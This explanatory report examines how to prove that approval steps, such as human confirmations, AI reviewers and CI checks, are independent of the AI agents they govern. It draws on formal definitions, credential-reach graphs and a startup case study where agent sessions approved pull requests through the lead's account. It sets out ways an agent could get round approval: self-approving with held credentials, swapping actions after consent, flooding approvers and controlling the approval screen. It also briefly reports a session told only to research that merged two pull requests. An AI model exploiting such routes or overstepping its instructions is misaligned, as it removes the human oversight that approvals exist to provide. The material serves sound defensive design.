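# Proving that a reviewer or confirmer is independent of the AI agent it governs

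## What an approval step is and what independence requires

An approval step is a control that stops an AI agent from carrying out a consequential action until another party consents. An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to act through tools for whoever deployed it, for example by sending email, editing files, running programs or moving money. The consenting party, the approver, may be a person, a second AI model or a program such as a test suite. Approval steps are common. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) cites a survey of 21 production agent systems, 15 of which relied on some form of approval while the agent runs. The step protects anyone only if the agent cannot supply the consent itself, use consent given for one action to carry out another, or control everything the approver sees. How far anyone can prove this depends partly on cryptography,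 on how an organisation sets up its accounts and machines, and on how often approvers make mistakes.

Suppose an agent that does the bookkeeping for a small firm asks to pay a supplier 4,800 euros. The payment system holds the request, and a minute later the word "approved" appears in the log and the money leaves. Or suppose a coding agent proposes a change to a company's login page, "approved" appears in the log, and the change goes live. Neither log shows whether a person checked what the agent did. The payment log would look the same if the firm's bookkeeper checked the account number against the invoice and consented, if the agent changed the account number after the bookkeeper consented, if the bookkeeper read only a summary that the agent wrote, or if no person took part at all.

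*Out-of-band approval* (Kwak, 2026) describes a case in which an agent approves its own request with no person involved. The agent holds an administrator's credential, runs a command that a policy program flags for review, and then approves the request with the same credential. The system accepts the approval because it checks only whether the account has permission to approve. Kwak works for AlpacaX, which sells a product to prevent this failure, and names no incident, so the case shows that the flaw is possible but not how common it is.

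### Gates, code review, digests and signatures

The gate is the mechanism that holds an action back until it is approved. In the payment example, the gate is in the payment system; in software development, it is usually in the platform that hosts the code. Developers keep the current version of a program in a shared branch, and a pull request is a proposed change to that branch. A reviewer compares the new code with the old and approves or rejects the change, and the platform lets the author merge it only if it is approved. Most teams also use continuous integration (CI), in which a server automatically builds the changed program and runs its tests. If the platform blocks the merge until a particular CI test run passes, that run is a required check, and the test suite acts as an approver. Coding agents write tests as well as code, so an agent may have written some of the tests used to approve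 its own changes.

Gate designs often use two pieces of cryptography. The simpler is the hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length (256 bits for the widely used SHA-256). The same data always gives the same string, any change to the data gives a quite different string, and nobody knows a feasible way to find two pieces of data that share one. Hashing a full description of an action gives a fingerprint of that action, called the action digest. The digest covers only what the description includes, so if the description of the payment leaves out the supplier's account number, the agent can change that number without changing the digest.

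A digital signature uses two keys, a private key that the signer keeps secret and a public key that the signer publishes. Signing a message requires the private key, but anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the message. A passkey is a private signing key on a person's phone or laptop. Websites use passkeys through a standard called WebAuthn, and the device usually requires a fingerprint, a face or a PIN before it signs. A valid signature over an action digest shows that someone or something used the private key on exactly that digest, but not who was holding the device or what was on its screen.

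### Separation of duties before AI agents

Separation of duties, the rule that nobody may both propose and approve a sensitive action, is much older than AI agents. In 1975 Saltzer and Schroeder listed eight design principles for computer security in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. One was separation of privilege, the principle that a lock with two keys is more robust than a lock with one. They credited R. Needham with seeing in 1973 that this applied to computers, and gave as examples the bank deposit box and the nuclear weapon that fires only when two people give the correct command. They explained that different people, organisations or programs can hold the two keys, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open the lock. The second key adds this protection only if it is kept separately from the first.

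In the same paper, Saltzer and Schroeder use the word "prescript" for something very like an approval step: a rule that someone must follow before gaining access, which leaves room for human judgment about whether the access is needed. They also warn that it is hard to tell what a party can do. To find out whether a user named O'Hara could ever access file X, they advised checking whether O'Hara has access now, then whether O'Hara can change the file's permissions, then whether O'Hara can change who may change those permissions, and so on. Similarly, an agent that lacks permission to approve today but can edit the list of approvers could give itself that permission.

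In 1987 David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of Ernst and Whinney compared military with commercial security policy. They argued that businesses worry more about fraud and error in their records than about leaked secrets, and that one of their main defences is to split a transaction into steps that different people carry out. The paper prompted a workshop that October, with the National Bureau of Standards (now the National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST) among the sponsors. The results are in NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*. In practice the rule often applies to each transaction rather than to job titles. A clerk may prepare payment vouchers on some days and issue cheques on others, but may not issue the cheque for a voucher they prepared, so a computer can enforce the rule only if it can tell the clerks apart.

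NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the catalogue of safeguards that US federal agencies use, now includes both separation of duties (AC-5) and dual authorization (AC-3(2)). Under AC-5, organisations identify which duties should be held by different individuals and set access rights to match. Under AC-3(2), two authorized individuals approve a command before it runs, and NIST suggests rotating those individuals to make collusion less likely.

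NIST wrote both controls with people in mind, as Kwak also points out. Two employees have separate logins and separate judgment, so they have to conspire to defeat the control. An agent with two logins can pass a check that only counts accounts, without an accomplice. An employee who approves a change may also have to answer for it, whereas Dykstra (2026) observes in *Accountable partial understanding* that an agent's approval makes nobody responsible unless someone has designed the surrounding system to assign responsibility.

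NIST's minor release of the catalogue in August 2025 left both controls unchanged. In October 2026, however, NIST published ten tenets for managing agents' identities. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, these treat every agent as an accountable identity of its own, distinct from the people it works for, and separate what an agent may do from what it decides to try. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* reports that in the same month NIST and two US security agencies advised organisations that train or evaluate agents to build their controls on the expectation that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. It makes sense to judge an approval step by the same standard, assuming that the agent will use anything it can get at.

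### Reach and the definition of an independent approval

Kodathala and colleagues turn this standard into a formal definition. They start from two-factor login, in which a person gives a password and then a one-time code. If the person types both into a fake login page, the same thief gets both, and the two factors protect no better than one. The second factor is valuable only when an attacker who has the first cannot get it. Likewise, taking over an agent should not be enough to produce the approval.

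An agent's reach is everything an attacker gets by taking over the agent. It includes the agent's memory and context (the text it is working from), every tool it can invoke, every output it reads, every surface it can read or write (including its chat with the user), the machine it runs on, and any credential on that machine. It also has to include anything the agent can obtain through another party or by changing a setting, as O'Hara's case illustrates.

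Outside the reach stands a gateway, a program on a separate machine through which every consequential action must pass. When the agent sends a request q, the gateway turns it into a standard description Δ and computes a digest h:

Δ = Canon(q)

h = SHA-256(JCS(Δ))

Canon removes differences in form that do not change the action, such as two ways of writing the same file path. JCS writes structured data in a fixed way, so the same data always gives the same bytes. The description covers the tool, all its arguments, and context such as the user and the session, but excludes anything the agent writes to explain or justify the action.

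An approval mechanism consists of a prompt that the person sees, a response that the person gives, and a check that decides whether the action may run. Kodathala and colleagues list six ways in which such a mechanism can fall within the agent's reach. The agent may be able to

- read an accepted response, or reconstruct one;
- forge a response, meaning that it computes an acceptable one without the person;
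- answer the prompt, because the response travels over a channel the agent can use;
- overlay the prompt, so that what the person sees depends on something the agent chose other than the action itself (text in an area marked as untrusted does not count);
- substitute a different action for the one the person approved;
- replay a response, so that one approval runs an action twice or in another session.

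Any one of these is enough to make the mechanism, in their terms, single-factor with respect to the agent. The definition of independence then takes the form that cryptographers use for encryption and signatures. A mechanism gives an independent approval if, for every efficient adversary that controls the agent's reach and for every honest approver,

Pr[an action Δ* runs that the approver has approved neither directly nor through a standing permission] is negligible.

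"Efficient" rules out attackers with unlimited computing power, and "negligible" means about as small as the chance of guessing a secret key. An "honest" approver is one who is not working with the agent, though they may still be tired or careless.

The adversary in this definition is an agent that behaves as badly as it can. It chooses every action and every word of explanation, retries, sends floods of requests, changes arguments after approval, and impersonates its owner wherever it can. This assumption is useful even if nobody thinks a particular agent is hostile. Dykstra notes that anyone who can influence an agent's inputs can steer how it interprets its task, for instance by planting instructions in a document it will retrieve. A proof that relied on the agent's good conduct would fail in the cases the approval step was built to handle.

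For designing and testing real systems, Kodathala and colleagues break the goal into seven properties:

- P1, agent independence: nothing in the agent's reach can read, forge, answer, overlay or replay the approval.
- P2, effect binding: the action that runs has the same digest as the action the person approved, and the person's signature covers that digest.
- P3, freshness and single use: each approval carries a one-time value and an expiry time, and leads to at most one execution.
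- P4, trusted rendering: trusted code computes everything on the approval screen from the action itself, except for one area marked as the agent's untrusted explanation, and two different actions never produce the same screen.
- P5, non-repudiation: an outsider who has only the person's public key can verify that the person's device signed this digest for this request.
- P6, scope integrity: a standing permission such as "allow similar" covers only actions that match the approved one in every argument, apart from fields that the signed permission frees within a stated limit. It also runs out after a set time and number of uses.
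- P7, flood resistance: the agent cannot win approval by sheer volume, because the gateway limits the rate of requests, caps the number waiting, merges duplicates and locks out a requester after repeated refusals.

P1 to P6 are each either true or false of a design, but P7 is more a matter of degree. In experiments with a simulated approver who sometimes misses details, flooding succeeded every time without the limits and in 45 to 60 percent of trials with them, because each request the limits still allow is another chance for the approver to miss something.

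Under this definition, an approval's independence depends on whether the agent can reach what is needed to give it, whatever kind of approval it is. Security courses sort login factors into something a person knows, has or is, but these categories don't determine whether an approval is independent. The secret from which an app generates one-time codes is out of the agent's reach while it stays only on the user's phone, but the agent can reach a copy saved in a file on its own machine. It can also reach a passkey on that machine, so a passkey isn't always stronger than a typed code.

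An agent's reach also changes over time. Suppose a firm sends its approval links by email, and six months later someone gives the agent a browser that is already signed in to the approver's mailbox. The agent can now approve its own requests, even though nobody has changed the approval step. A proof of independence therefore holds for a particular inventory of the agent's tools and credentials, and somebody has to redo that inventory whenever the agent gets a new tool or credential.

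### Four approvals of the same payment

The bookkeeping firm could ask for consent to the 4,800-euro payment in several ways. The table applies the six tests to four of them.

| Can the agent… | "Yes" in the agent's chat | One-time code typed into that chat | Passkey on the agent's own laptop | Passkey on a phone that signs the exact action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| read a response? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
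| forge one? | Yes | No, if the secret behind the codes is elsewhere | Yes, unless the key needs a fingerprint or similar | No |
| answer the prompt? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| overlay the prompt? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| substitute another action? | Yes, unless the gate holds the action fixed | Yes | No, if the signature covers the digest | No |
| replay the response? | Yes, unless the gate prevents it | No, if the gate accepts each code once | No, if the gate accepts each signature once | No |

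A "yes" in the chat is very weak evidence of approval, because the agent writes the question and anyone who can write in the chat can answer it. Kodathala and colleagues describe a case from *Agents of Chaos*, a two-week red-team study in which researchers probed agents for weaknesses. One agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset. Both confirmations came in the same conversation from the person who had requested the reset, who was not the agent's owner. Asking twice over the same channel gave the agent no better evidence than asking once.

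The one-time code is a small improvement because the agent cannot invent a valid code, so somebody with the code generator must have taken part. But the six digits contain no information about the payee or the amount, so an agent that receives a code for the supplier's payment can use it for another payment. When Kodathala and colleagues had a scripted agent change the arguments after approval, the change succeeded every time against one-time codes. A 2018 European regulation had already addressed this weakness for human customers making remote payments. It requires that the code be linked to the amount and the payee, that the payer see both, and that the code become invalid if either changes.

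The passkey on the laptop uses the same cryptography as the one on the phone, so it is easy to misjudge how independent it is of the agent. If programs on the laptop can use the key without the person doing anything, the agent can sign for itself. If a secure chip requires a fingerprint, the agent cannot sign alone, but it still controls the screen. It can display the supplier's payment while sending the chip a different one to sign, so the person's fingerprint authorises a payment they never saw.

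One experimental result seems to count against this. Kodathala and colleagues compared their phone-based design with a confirmation that trusted code displays on the agent's own machine, with no second device and no signature. The results were the same in 137 of 140 scripted comparisons, and the other three differed only because just one of the designs offered standing permissions. They report this as a negative result for the second device and explain that none of their experiments let the attacker take over the machine's display. The attacker they tested could therefore control less than the attacker in the definition. If the firm can keep the agent from taking over the laptop's display, a confirmation on the laptop stops the same attacks, but most people who run an agent under their own user account cannot guarantee that.

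With the phone, the gateway sends the approval screen straight to the device, the device signs a value that commits to the digest, and the gateway runs the action it stored at the start, whatever the agent sends later. Kodathala and colleagues give a machine-checked proof that this works under stated hypotheses. The "No" entries in the last column therefore hold only if the gateway and the phone are sound, the key on file is the bookkeeper's, and every payment passes through the gateway. The approval page must also show the same action that it asks the phone to sign, because the part of the phone that makes the signature does not display what it signs.

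### Independence of evidence and independence of error

An approval can pass all six tests and still let a bad payment through. Kodathala and colleagues call their condition necessary but not sufficient, because a person can approve a harmful action that the screen describes truthfully. Suppose the agent made up the invoice. The bookkeeper's phone shows 4,800 euros and the correct account number, and the bookkeeper finds that both match the invoice.

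The definition covers independence of control, meaning that the agent cannot produce, alter or reuse the approval. Catching the forged invoice requires independence of evidence, meaning that what the approver judges does not come only from the agent. An approver with good evidence can still overlook the same things the agent gets wrong, and one without that tendency has independence of error. An approver can have any combination of the three. A second copy of the agent's model, running on a separate machine and fetching the order from the supplier's records, has independence of control and of evidence but would probably overlook the same mistakes as the agent. An auditor with good judgment and full access to the accounts offers no protection if the agent can log in as the auditor.

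They also call for different kinds of proof. Independence of control allows a logical proof of the form "if these keys and machines are outside the agent's reach, then no unapproved action runs". The proof doesn't establish that they are outside the agent's reach, so someone has to inspect permissions, credentials, network paths and settings. Inspection without the logical argument is also weak, because the inspector can't know which items matter.

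Independence of evidence is mostly a matter of inspection. One lists everything the approver sees and traces each item back to whoever could have written it. Logic does help with one negative result. Suppose a harmless action and a harmful one come with exactly the same description, and the approver has nothing else to go on. Then the approver must treat them alike:

Pr(refuse | harmful) = Pr(refuse | harmless)

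When an approver sees only the agent's descriptions, and these are identical for harmful and harmless actions, even a skilled approver can catch more of the harmful ones only by refusing just as many of the harmless ones. Kodathala and colleagues deliberately included a harmful and a harmless action with byte-identical descriptions among their test cases. Descriptions that differ may also mislead. According to Dykstra, current models write with nearly constant fluency whether or not they have sound grounds, so an approver can easily accept a plausible explanation in place of evidence.

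Trusted rendering (P4) solves only part of this. It reliably shows the bookkeeper what the payment is, but to check whether the firm owes the money, the bookkeeper needs an order or a delivery note from a source the agent cannot write to. A code reviewer likewise needs the actual difference between the two versions, and test results from a machine the agent does not control.

For independence of error the main tool is measurement. The quantity that matters is

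Pr(harmful action runs) = Pr(agent proposes it) × Pr(approver misses it | agent proposed it)

Suppose an agent proposes a harmful payment once in 100 requests, and an approver misses one harmful payment in 20 when auditors test with their own examples. If the approver's mistakes are unrelated to the agent's, one request in 2,000 results in a harmful payment. If the approver tends to be fooled by the same things as the agent and misses 12 in 20 of the harmful payments this agent actually proposes, the rate is 12 in 2,000. These numbers are invented, but testing on convenient examples will hide this kind of gap. The question of independence is most pressing when the approver is another AI model, since the two models may have learned from much the same data.

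Inspection is a rough substitute for testing. For filters that screen data moving between secure networks, NIST defines independence as a different code base with different supporting libraries, running as separate processes, and gives the example of two JPEG filters that use different vendors' libraries. This rules out a bug in a shared library, but not two teams making the same mistake, which only a test on the agent's real errors would show.

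Even a measured miss rate covers only the cases that were tested, and a hostile agent will look for actions its approver tends to miss. Kodathala and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own figures, since their scripted agent used only one technique per scenario. They note that an attacker who tried every technique against each design would succeed more often against the weaker ones and might find attacks on their own design that the tests do not include.

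## Separate identities for agents and for the people who approve them

A gate that requires a second person's approval usually checks only that the approval came from a second account. GitHub, a platform where many companies keep their code, records which account approved a pull request, which version of the code it approved and when, but not whether the account's owner or an agent was using it. Two accounts on a change are evidence of two decision-makers only if each account could have been used only by its owner.

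Agents often use people's accounts because this requires no setup. A developer's laptop already holds the tokens (strings that a service accepts in place of a password) for pushing code, and an agent running on the laptop can read them. Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source servers that connect agents to outside services. Of these, 88 percent needed credentials, and 53 percent relied on fixed keys or personal access tokens, which work from any machine for anyone who copies them. Ganesan also describes a 2025 attack in which malicious software packages collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines, using the AI tools installed there to help search for them.

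### The who-can-act-as-whom test

To find out whether an agent could supply an approval, one can draw a graph with a point for every person, agent session, program, machine, account and credential. (A session is one running instance of an agent, with its own task and context.) An arrow runs from x to y if whoever controls x can act as y. The arrows come from several places:

- logins: whoever controls a laptop controls the accounts signed in on it;
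- tokens: whoever can read a stored token can act as the account it belongs to;
- delegation: whoever can give orders to a program that follows them can act as that program;
- account recovery: whoever reads a mailbox that receives password-reset links can take over the account;
- administration: whoever can reset passwords, issue tokens or appoint approvers can act as an approver.

Some of these steps need several things at once, such as a mailbox and a phone. It is therefore better to write each arrow as a rule S → y, meaning that whoever controls everything in the set S can act as y. For an agent a, start with R₀ = {a} and repeat

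Rₙ₊₁ = Rₙ ∪ {y : S → y is a rule and S ⊆ Rₙ}

until nothing new appears. The result, R(a), is called the closure, and it contains every identity within the agent's reach. Let P be the set of agents that can propose an action, and K the set of credentials whose approval the gate counts. The test is

R(a) ∩ K = ∅ for every a in P.

If the test passes, no agent in P can produce an approval by itself. To use an approving credential, the agent would need a chain of rules that leads to it, and the closure contains everything such a chain can reach. This proof assumes that the list of rules is complete and that the gate counts nothing outside K. The first assumption is harder to check, because a single forgotten token breaks it. Saltzer and Schroeder follow the same kind of chain, for one user and one file, when they ask what O'Hara could ever access.

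No arrow leads into a person, because the person still decides, even though an agent may mislead them or wear them down with requests. The test therefore covers only approvals that the agent could produce without that person.

A weaker test would require only that no single agent can use both the account that proposes a change and the account that approves it. Suppose one agent can act only as Ada and another only as Ben. The first opens a pull request as Ada, and the second approves it as Ben. This arrangement passes the weaker test even though no person has taken part. It fails the stricter test because both agents can propose changes and each holds an approving credential.

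### A team with two people, three sessions and a CI bot

Suppose Ada and Ben run a small software company. Their gate requires one approval from any account other than the one that opened the pull request. Each of them has a coding session on their own laptop. A support session on a rented server reads Ada's mailbox and turns customers' bug reports into pull requests. A CI bot, whose account has permission to push and review code, runs whatever instructions are in a file in the repository. Such a bot can also approve pull requests. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (Chung and Hassan, 2026) points out that GitHub's own automation service can already submit reviews, approve changes and merge them.

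The team's rules are

Ada's coding session → Ada's laptop → Ada's account

Ben's coding session → Ben's laptop → Ben's account

support session → Ada's mailbox → Ada's account

Ada's account → CI bot, and Ben's account → CI bot

The last line is true because either account can edit the file that the bot runs. The table shows which approving credentials each session can reach as the team makes three changes, one after another.

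| Arrangement | Ada's coding session | Ben's coding session | Support session |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first set up | Ada, CI bot | Ben, CI bot | Ada, CI bot |
| The bot's approvals no longer count | Ada | Ben | Ada |
| Sessions have their own accounts and run on machines where nobody is signed in | None | None | Ada |
| Resetting Ada's password also requires Ada's phone | None | None | None |

At the start, any session can open a pull request under a person's name and approve it as the bot. Discounting the bot's approvals does not fix this. GitHub does not let an account approve its own pull request, but a session can open one as the bot and approve it as Ada or Ben.

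Giving the sessions their own accounts and moving them off the machines where Ada and Ben are signed in keeps the two coding sessions out of Ada's and Ben's accounts. It doesn't stop the support session, which can get into Ada's account without the laptop by requesting a new password and reading the reset link in her mailbox. Requiring the phone for a reset as well changes the rule to {mailbox, phone} → Ada's account, which blocks the support session because it has only the mailbox. All three sessions can still influence what the CI bot runs, so the team's required test results need separate protection.

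### Approvals under the lead's account at Bashi AI

*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) describes a real team that would fail this test. Bashi AI, a London startup, builds credit-analysis software for funds. Manji, its technical lead, worked with two engineers and directed many parallel sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Some sessions wrote code. A project-management session reviewed the engineers' pull requests and approved them through Manji's GitHub account, and an orchestrator session merged pull requests through the same account. The engineers' agents used the engineers' accounts, and no agent had its own GitHub account. The company was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, which examines how a firm protects its clients' data, and planned to use approval by a non-author as evidence that it controlled changes to its product.

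The study covers all 786 pull requests that the company merged between 21 July and 16 October 2026. GitHub's records gave the account and time of each approval and merge. To find out which ones an agent had carried out, Manji searched the saved transcripts of agent sessions for commands that approve or merge a pull request, then matched each command to the event that followed on GitHub. The event had to come within ten minutes of a direct command, or within four hours of a script that waited for tests. Manji checked 15 approval matches and 15 merge matches by hand and found one mistake, a merge credited to a command that had been stopped when a later agent command had performed it.

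From 28 September, when the team began working under the approval rule, to the end of the study, Manji's account approved 86 pull requests from the engineers' accounts. Sessions submitted all 86 approvals. The account also made 317 merges. Sessions triggered 262 of them directly or through the team's merge scripts, and had set GitHub to merge another 24 automatically.

From 3 October enforcement stayed on, and 263 pull requests entered the main branch, not counting automatic updates of outside software. Manji recomputed the rule from GitHub's records and confirmed that all 263 had a valid approval from an account other than the author's. For 71 of them (27 percent), the only valid approval came from an agent session using Manji's account. Of those 71 changes, 57 also carried a marker showing that an agent had worked on them, so agents had worked on both the change and its approval, though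 the record named two people. The weaker test could miss this too, since one agent used an engineer's account and another used the lead's.

Some of the approvals for the 71 merges relayed a decision that Manji had made. Manji left others to sessions instructed to review critically and kept no record of which were which, so nobody can now reconstruct how many merges a person decided. For an auditor, this is nearly as bad as knowing that no person decided any of them, because the control exists to provide evidence of a human decision.

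The other 192 merges relied on approvals from the engineers' accounts, and 185 of those pull requests came from Manji's account. A second person probably did take part here, but the evidence is weaker because Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' machines and could not check whether agents submitted any of the approvals. One engineer said that review agents read the changes, ran the tests and drafted the reviews, after which the engineer checked the findings and decided what to post.

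Written instructions did not limit what the sessions could do with the accounts. In August a session that had been told only to research and report merged two pull requests, which the team discovered through a routine query. Of the 45 standing corrections that Manji later wrote for the agents, 35 existed only as text. This is a good reason to draw the graph from credentials rather than from the agents' instructions. At Bashi AI the lead's account could also change the protection settings, so the sessions could too.

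The study covers one firm with three engineers, and full enforcement lasted two weeks. Manji ran the agents, chose which incidents to record and managed the two engineers whose answers the study uses. These limits do not weaken the count of 86 out of 86, because it comes from matching commands to platform events, but the count does not show how common the practice is elsewhere.

Public data is little help in estimating how often agents approve work through people's accounts. Chung and Hassan studied 29,585 finished pull requests involving coding agents, nearly all from 2025, and found only 54 that an agent or other automated account had merged. In 33 of the 54, a human had completed a review first. The other 21 had no recorded review, but a person may have set them to merge automatically once the tests passed. Chung and Hassan classified an account as an agent if GitHub labelled it a bot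 or if its name contained a word such as "copilot" or "devin". The merges that sessions made through the lead's account at Bashi AI would very likely have counted as human under that method.

### Accounts of their own for agents

The obvious remedy is to give each agent its own account. *Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) compares the documentation of four coding tools, which differ in how far they do this by default. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent appears as the author of its changes, with the person who assigned the task as co-author. Devin also makes changes under a bot's name. Claude Code posts replies in review discussions under its user's account, and only a label in the text shows that an agent wrote them. Cursor's automations run under the login of the person who configured them until a team takes them over, and then under a shared service account.

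GitHub's audit log has a field that records whether an AI agent performed an action. Farrag and Saber found no documentation that GitHub would set this field for Cursor's service account. Relying on colleagues to know also seems unsafe. Manji asked the two engineers to rate their agreement that they knew whether a person or an agent had prepared a pull request from someone else's account, and they answered 2 and 3 out of 5.

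A new account helps only if the agent also loses access to the old one. If a company creates a bot account for Ada's coding session but leaves Ada's token on the same laptop, the closure still contains Ada's account. The agent will probably use the bot account in normal work, so the logs will look better, but the approval will be no more independent than before.

A separate account also doesn't stop the agent from approving changes. On GitHub, as Manji notes, the permission that lets an account open pull requests also lets it submit reviews, so the gate has to distinguish approvals that count from those that don't. One simple way is to deny agents write access, because GitHub counts only approvals from accounts that have it. An agent can still propose changes from its own copy of the repository. But many teams will want their agents to work in the main repository, and those teams need rules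 about whose approval counts.

### Code owners, last pushes and requesters

On GitHub, a team can list the people responsible for each part of its code in a file called CODEOWNERS and require one of them to approve any change to that part. If the file lists only people, agents can still comment and approve, but their approvals do not satisfy this requirement. Manji recommends this rule, though Bashi AI had not yet tried it. Three days after the study ended, the agents there still used the lead's account.

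According to GitHub's *About code owners*, one owner's approval is enough however many owners a file has, so a single agent on the code owners list can satisfy the rule for the files it owns without a human owner's approval. GitHub skips any line with a syntax error and assigns no owner if the named account doesn't exist or lacks write access. A later line overrides an earlier one, and a file that ends up with no owner needs approval only from someone with write access. Reviewers should therefore check which owner GitHub assigns to each file, since it may not be the one they would expect from the top of the list. The list also needs an owner, or an agent could add its own account through an ordinary pull request.

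GitHub's *Available rules for rulesets* describes a second way to do this. An administrator can name up to 15 teams and require a set number of approvals from each when a change affects particular files. For example, the rule can require approval from two people on the security team, which CODEOWNERS cannot do. The rule is part of the repository's settings, so a pull request cannot change it. But anyone who can add members to the security team can create an approver, so the graph needs an arrow for that.

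With last-push approval switched on, a pull request needs approval from someone other than the last account to add code to it. Without this option, Ben could add code to a pull request that an agent opened from its own account, then approve it. His approval would count because he did not open the pull request, even though he would be approving his own code. GitHub's *About protected branches* warns that the option leaves earlier approvals standing, and that a team worried about people adding unreviewed code to approved pull requests should have GitHub dismiss old approvals instead. The option also compares only accounts, so an agent that can use two accounts can push with one and approve with the other.

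Reviewers' objections also need protection. If a reviewer has requested changes and is unavailable, GitHub lets anyone with write access dismiss the objection, unless the team has restricted who may do so. In a repository that requires one approval, an agent with write access could dismiss Ben's objection, and Ada's earlier approval would then be enough to allow the merge.

GitHub applies a stricter rule to its own coding agent. Copilot cloud agent cannot approve or merge a pull request, and GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* explains that approval from the person who requested the work does not count toward the required number, so another reviewer has to approve. When an automation starts the agent, GitHub attributes the pull request to the automation's creator, who cannot approve it either. GitHub can apply this rule because it knows who gave its agent the task. For another company's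 agent, GitHub may be able to identify only a bot account, so the team would have to record the requester and apply the rule itself.

### Tokens that name both the user and the agent

Agents also act on payment systems, databases and cloud services, where a list of code owners doesn't help. These services need another way to tell an agent from the person it works for. Much of the current work on this extends existing standards for ordinary programs.

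With workload identity, the platform that starts a program gives it a short-lived credential, often a certificate, that identifies it, so the program doesn't need a person's password or a key that lasts for years. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating agents this way. The draft comes from people at companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta, and it combines existing standards without defining a new protocol. According to SecureW2's *The IETF Just Told AI Agents to Get Certificates*, an earlier version required each agent to have exactly one identifier and called fixed keys an antipattern. A working group at the IETF, the body that develops internet standards, has since adopted the draft and continues it under another name.

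A program's identity does not show whom the program is working for. Services can use OAuth for that, the common standard for letting a program act for a user without the user's password. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, a 2020 extension by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, lets a program swap one token for either a delegation token or an impersonation token. A delegation token names the user as the subject and the agent as the actor, in a field called "act". An impersonation token names only the user, so the service that receives it cannot tell the agent from the user.

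With delegation tokens, a gate can refuse any approval whose token names an agent in its "act" field. But a token without that field doesn't prove that a person approved. It may also come from an agent that holds an impersonation token or has copied the person's own token. The field helps to prove human approval only if the issuer never gives agents tokens that lack it and no agent can get at a person's token.

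The details of delegation are also unfinished. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, notes that existing specifications have no consistent way to classify actors, so a service may see an actor's name without knowing whether it belongs to an agent. When one agent hands work to another, the "act" field can also hold the earlier actors. But Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, note that the standard has no common rules for preserving and checking that chain across several exchanges. Both drafts propose ways to fill these gaps. In the United States, NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE) has a project on the same subject, and its *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* is still open for comments.

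### Agent keys and signed mandates

A well-designed token is of limited use if other programs can steal it. Ganesan proposes an equivalent of the passkey for agents, in which the agent never holds a credential. A separate program called the Agent Authenticator keeps the keys in secure hardware, with a different key for each agent and each service. The agent can request a signature, but it cannot read or copy the key. It also cannot choose which service the signature is for, because the software that runs the agent takes the service's address from the live connection. A web browser protects passkeys from fake websites in the same way.

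The agent's powers come from a mandate, a statement that a person signs with an ordinary passkey. It specifies the agent's key, the services and actions it covers, the actions that need fresh human approval, whether the agent may pass work on to other agents, and an expiry date. The authenticator checks each request against the mandate before signing, and the service checks again before it accepts the signature.

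In the graph, the agent can then reach only what its mandate allows. The person's passkey stays on the person's own device, so no arrow leads to it. If the agent passes work to another agent, the new mandate must be a subset of the old one in its services and actions and may not last longer. An agent without the power to approve therefore cannot create a helper that has it:

if approve ∉ M and M′ ⊆ M, then approve ∉ M′

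This covers only mandates that derive from one another. If Ada signs a mandate that lets one agent propose payments and Ben signs a mandate that lets another agent approve them, both agents stay within their mandates and no person looks at the payment. Whoever issues mandates has to check the whole set against the gate, because each mandate can look harmless on its own.

Ganesan also defines four assurance levels, from keys held in ordinary software to hardware that isolates both the agent's keys and its code. For example, a service could require the second-highest level plus human approval before an agent can publish software. The level measures how hard the key is to steal or misuse, so it is not evidence that a person made the decision.

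Ganesan has not built this design, and argues for its security informally, without a formal proof. One weakness is that most desktop operating systems cannot attest which program requested a signature, so the authenticator has to determine this in software, and an attacker with administrator rights can defeat the check. On many developers' laptops, the agent runs under an account that can obtain those rights, so the design is likely to work best where the agent has its own machine.

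### One person on both sides, or only agents

Separate accounts can make it easier for people to approve changes they requested themselves. While Ada's agent works under Ada's account, GitHub will not count Ada's approval of the agent's pull requests, because the author and approver are the same account. Once the agent has its own account, Ada can ask it for a change and approve the result. The who-can-act-as-whom test still passes, because the agent cannot access Ada's account.

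Whether this matters depends on what the approval is for. If the worry is that the agent will do something Ada did not want, Ada is a reasonable approver and may be the best one, because Ada knows what the request was. If the worry is that Ada will make a mistake or commit fraud, Ada's approval adds nothing. Separation of duties was meant for the second worry, and it needs one more condition:

approver ≠ the person for whom the agent acted

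GitHub's rule about requesters enforces this condition for Copilot. A two-person company can satisfy it by having the other person approve, but someone who works alone cannot. The condition is harder to check when Ada's request passes through several agents before one opens the pull request, and the missing rules for delegation chains become a practical problem there. At Bashi AI, most of the 185 merges in which an engineer's account approved a pull request from Manji's account probably met the condition, but the records are not enough to confirm it.

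In the opposite case, both the proposer and the approver are agents, and no person is involved. The test rules this out as long as every agent that holds an approving credential can also propose actions, because such an agent fails by itself. An agent that can only approve passes, since it is not in P. Some companies will want such an agent. GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced an option, off by default, to count its AI reviewer's approvals. But if the approving agent reads messages from the proposing agent and acts on them, the proposing agent may be able to give it orders. A cautious team would draw an arrow for that possibility, and then the test fails. A team that leaves the arrow out is assuming that the approving agent resists such instructions, which has to be measured because inspecting accounts can't prove it.

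Requiring more approvals does not help if agents can supply them all. Anyone who can create bot accounts can create as many approvers as the rule requires. Requiring multiple approvals helps only if the gate counts just those from a fixed list of people whose accounts agents cannot access.

### Proof of a key and proof of a person

Each of these remedies ends with a signature or a login, so each proves only that a credential was used. GitHub marks the Copilot agent's changes as "Verified" because the agent signs them. The mark is good evidence that the agent made the changes and that nobody altered them afterwards, but it doesn't show that a person has checked the code.

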